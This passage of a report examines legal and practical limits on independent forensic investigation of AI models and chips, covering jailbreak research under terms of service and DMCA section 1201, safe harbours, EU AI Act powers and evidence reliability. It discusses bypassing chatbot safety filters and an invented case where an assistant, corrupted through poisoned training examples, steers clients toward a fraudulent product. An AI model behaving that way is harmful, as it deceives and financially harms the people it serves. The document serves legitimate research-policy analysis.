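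Supply-chain tracing raises fewer legal problems for the investigator, who only asks questions, but companies may have legal reasons not to answer. The directive includes information about customers and suppliers among the things businesses may keep confidential, and a manufacturer may have promised its distributors not to reveal it. The directive doesn't affect rules that let public authorities collect such information, so customs officers may be able to demand records that Conflict Armament Research can only request.

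### Probing a hosted model

Researchers usually need an account to probe a hosted model, and they have to accept the provider's terms, which often forbid reverse engineering, bypassing safety measures or sending too many requests. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* gives the example of researchers who want to assess threats to US national security by jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the companies' policies forbid. Researchers who do it anyway risk a ban or legal action. Companies have a fair reason for these terms, since a researcher's jailbreak looks much like an attacker's, but the terms also let them shut out critics.

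American researchers also worried about section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works. If a safety filter counted as such a measure, using a prompt to bypass it might be illegal. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI models. Supporters asked to widen it to "trustworthiness" research, which also covers outputs such as sexual imagery and copied material.

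The Register recommended denying the petition, and the Librarian agreed in October 2024. The Register accepted that the research was valuable and probably didn't infringe copyright (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024). But she found that the obstacles came from the companies' control of their platforms, since they could close accounts, limit requests and enforce their terms regardless of section 1201. She also thought it unlikely that the research involved the kind of circumvention that the section forbids. Someone who types into a chatbot may never gain access to the model as a copyrighted work, because other programs relay messages between the user and the model.

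According to a paper submitted by the academic researchers, independent evaluation was concentrated on Meta's open models because researchers could run them locally without fear of losing an account. This evidence strongly supports her first point.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, reached the opposite conclusion. According to the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), it agreed that section 1201 wouldn't apply to most of the activities described, but thought certain prompts might fall under the prohibition. It also believed researchers who said the law had discouraged their work.

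The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* describes the reasoning as good news because it implies that common research techniques don't violate section 1201 on their own. That interpretation is reasonable, but the Register wrote only that a violation was unlikely, and a court could disagree. The decision also left the terms of service in place. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Librarian called the process "ill-suited" to fundamental policy questions about new technologies and urged Congress to consider them.

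In the round now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets 7 December 2026 as the first deadline for comments on ten proposed classes of exemption. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption for which she received a petition, except one for repairing medical devices. The renewals should therefore include the exemption for security research, for which Blaze and Bellovin petitioned, and would run from October 2027 to October 2030. Under the reasoning used in the 2024 round, companies could still close a researcher's account even if a new exemption for AI research were granted.

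### Promises not to sue

In March 2024 more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour for outside evaluation of AI, which would protect evaluators from liability if they kept to certain conditions. Leading companies had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage third parties to find and report problems. Almost a year later, few had kept the pledge, according to a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists.

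According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department gave security researchers some protection in 2022, when it announced that it would no longer seek charges against those acting in good faith under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal hacking law. Companies can still sue, because the policy applies only to prosecutors. It is also unclear how far the policy covers someone who tests a chatbot for bias rather than for security flaws.

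On 20 January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting software flaws, launched a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement for companies to adopt (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne describes a safe harbour as an organisation's statement that it authorises good-faith research and won't take legal action over it. Such a statement binds only the organisation that makes it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that policymakers as well as developers create safe harbours, but only for auditors who follow established good practice.

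These promises are a poor fit for some forensic questions. HackerOne defines good-faith security research as looking for a flaw or vulnerability. When a reseller secretly serves a cheaper model, the substitution is deliberate rather than a flaw to be fixed, and the reseller is unlikely to authorise anyone to investigate it.

Researchers usually have to disclose problems responsibly in return for protection. In coordinated flaw disclosure, a researcher reports a problem privately and gives the developer time to fix it before publishing. The practice comes from software security, and proposals for AI extend it to harmful behaviour. HackerOne's definition of a safe harbour includes ethical disclosure, but researchers can rely on a safe harbour only where a company has adopted one.

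Telling a developer about a dangerous flaw before publishing makes sense, but it also gives the developer time to change the evidence. A researcher who plans to dispute a developer's claim therefore needs a complete record before making contact. A chip laboratory can warn a manufacturer with less risk, because the manufacturer can't alter a chip that the laboratory already has.

### What the European Commission can demand

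Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over technical documentation and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses, or supplies misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

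An outsider has none of these powers. A university or newspaper can send the Commission its findings and hope that officials ask the questions it couldn't. The public may still not learn the answers, because the trade-secrets directive doesn't release authorities from their confidentiality duties.

Other parts of the Act should eventually improve the records available to investigators. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that high-risk AI systems will have to log events automatically, and that their providers will have to keep those logs and report serious incidents. A July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

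### What each level of access supports

A finding may have to withstand a challenge in court, so investigators maintain a chain of custody, the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did with it. For a digital file, they compute a hash when they acquire it, store the file so that nobody can alter it, and log every transfer.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun build their process model for AI forensics around four phases: collection, preservation, analysis and reporting. They show how access changes each one with an invented incident. A financial advice firm uses an AI assistant from another company, and the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. Three parties investigate:

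| Investigator | Main evidence | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's provider (white-box) | Weights and training data | Corrupted training examples led to the steering | High |
| The advice firm (grey-box) | Logs, prompts, stored documents and records of the assistant's actions | A suspicious stored document doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, and the policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
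| The regulator (black-box) | Reported outputs and whatever the others hand over | The harmful behaviour was systematic, but its cause is uncertain | Low |

These ratings make sense for the cause of the behaviour, but the provider has the most to lose as well as the best evidence, so if it blamed the firm's documents, someone else would need to check its report. An outsider also often doesn't need to know the cause. The Amsterdam court never learned which safeguard had failed in Grok, yet one video was enough to raise reasonable doubt about a claim that such videos were impossible.

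Dehghantanha and Homayoun also rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. The contents of a processor's memory may last less than one request. The full text given to the model, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents, is usually lost unless somebody logged it. Weights and training data last much longer, but they normally stay with the developer. Outsiders therefore tend to arrive too late for the short-lived evidence and have no right to the weights and training data. The process model is still preliminary, and nobody has tested it on a collection of real investigations.

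Some useful traces lie outside the model. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, catalogue the traces an AI system leaves from planning to use. Renting training hardware can leave contracts, payment records and usage logs, and buying a dataset can leave bank records and evidence of negotiations. A third party may still hold data about users after the company has deleted its own copy. Police can pursue much of this as they would a smuggling case. Staeves and colleagues note that many other traces have no established method of analysis.

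### Repeating a test when the model has changed

Tests on files are the easiest to repeat independently. Anyone who has the same open-weight model, confirmed by its hash, can rerun a comparison years later. A second laboratory can usually buy another copy of a chip, although its dies may come from a different batch. With a hosted model, the tester keeps only the answers, and the provider can change or retire the system that produced them. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

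Chance can also make a repetition fail. Suppose a chatbot gives a forbidden answer 5% of the time. A second tester who tries 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it (0.95²⁰), even if nothing has changed. With 60 tries, the chance falls to about 5%.

A black-box tester can keep a full record and hash it to rule out later edits, but the hash doesn't show that the service gave the recorded answers. Two teams testing separately in the same week would be more convincing.

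The missing tool is what Dehghantanha and Homayoun call "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties an observed answer to the exact model, settings and retrieved documents behind it. Without it, anyone who tests the service later has to assume that it is still the system that caused the harm. Only the provider could supply this record, so outsiders would again depend on its cooperation.

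### Who the examiners are and what they gain

Almost everybody who has the skill and money for this work also has an interest in the result. That interest is obvious when Ukraine examines Russian drones during a war, but less so when a government funds the organisation doing the work. The EU, for example, supports Conflict Armament Research's tracing, and many of the weapons the organisation documents come from states that the EU opposes. Such funding is more likely to affect which weapons get traced than whether someone misreads a serial number, so general conclusions drawn from the cases warrant more caution than any one trace.

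For commercial laboratories such as TechInsights, a surprising discovery is good advertising, though a rival that opens the same chip can expose a mistake.

Competing developers need the closest scrutiny because they can choose which comparisons to publish. Suppose a company compares its model with 50 unrelated ones, using a test that wrongly flags unrelated models 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If the company publishes only a false match, the accusation looks much stronger than it is, so readers need to know how many comparisons the company made.

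Auditors whom the developer pays have a different problem, since they may lose the next contract if their report is harsh. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, rules to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and a non-profit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the company under audit. Uninvited examiners don't face this pressure, but they should still disclose who pays them.

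### How much of the method to publish

Publishing a method lets other people find its mistakes. The accusation against Upstage's Solar model was refuted within days because anyone could repeat the calculation on public files. A second analysis of the microscope images from the 2023 study of altered chips found the replaced cells that the first had missed.

Publication can also teach people how to avoid detection. Conflict Armament Research published an article in late 2022 explaining how it dated Russia's Kh-101 missiles, and from early 2023 Russia reportedly ground off serial numbers, though the timing doesn't prove that the article was the reason. Auditors of AI services run the same risk if they publish their exact test questions.

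Trade secrets are another reason for restraint. The EU directive says that protecting them must not restrict investigative journalism, and it doesn't protect them when a disclosure serves the public interest by revealing directly relevant wrongdoing. These exceptions would help someone who exposes a false claim about a safeguard more than someone who publishes a complete circuit layout to show which factory made a chip.

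Examiners can often leave dangerous details out of what they publish. The U.S. Copyright Office found that researchers who bypassed chatbots' safeguards had limited the harm by redacting outputs or publishing only a few examples. For company audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests publishing a summary or redacted version of the report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

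It is harder to justify withholding a test's error rate, the number of comparisons or the examiner's funding. None of these would help a provider evade the test, and without them readers can't judge how much a match means. An examiner who keeps the test questions secret can still show them to an independent reviewer, as long as the developer being examined doesn't choose the reviewer.
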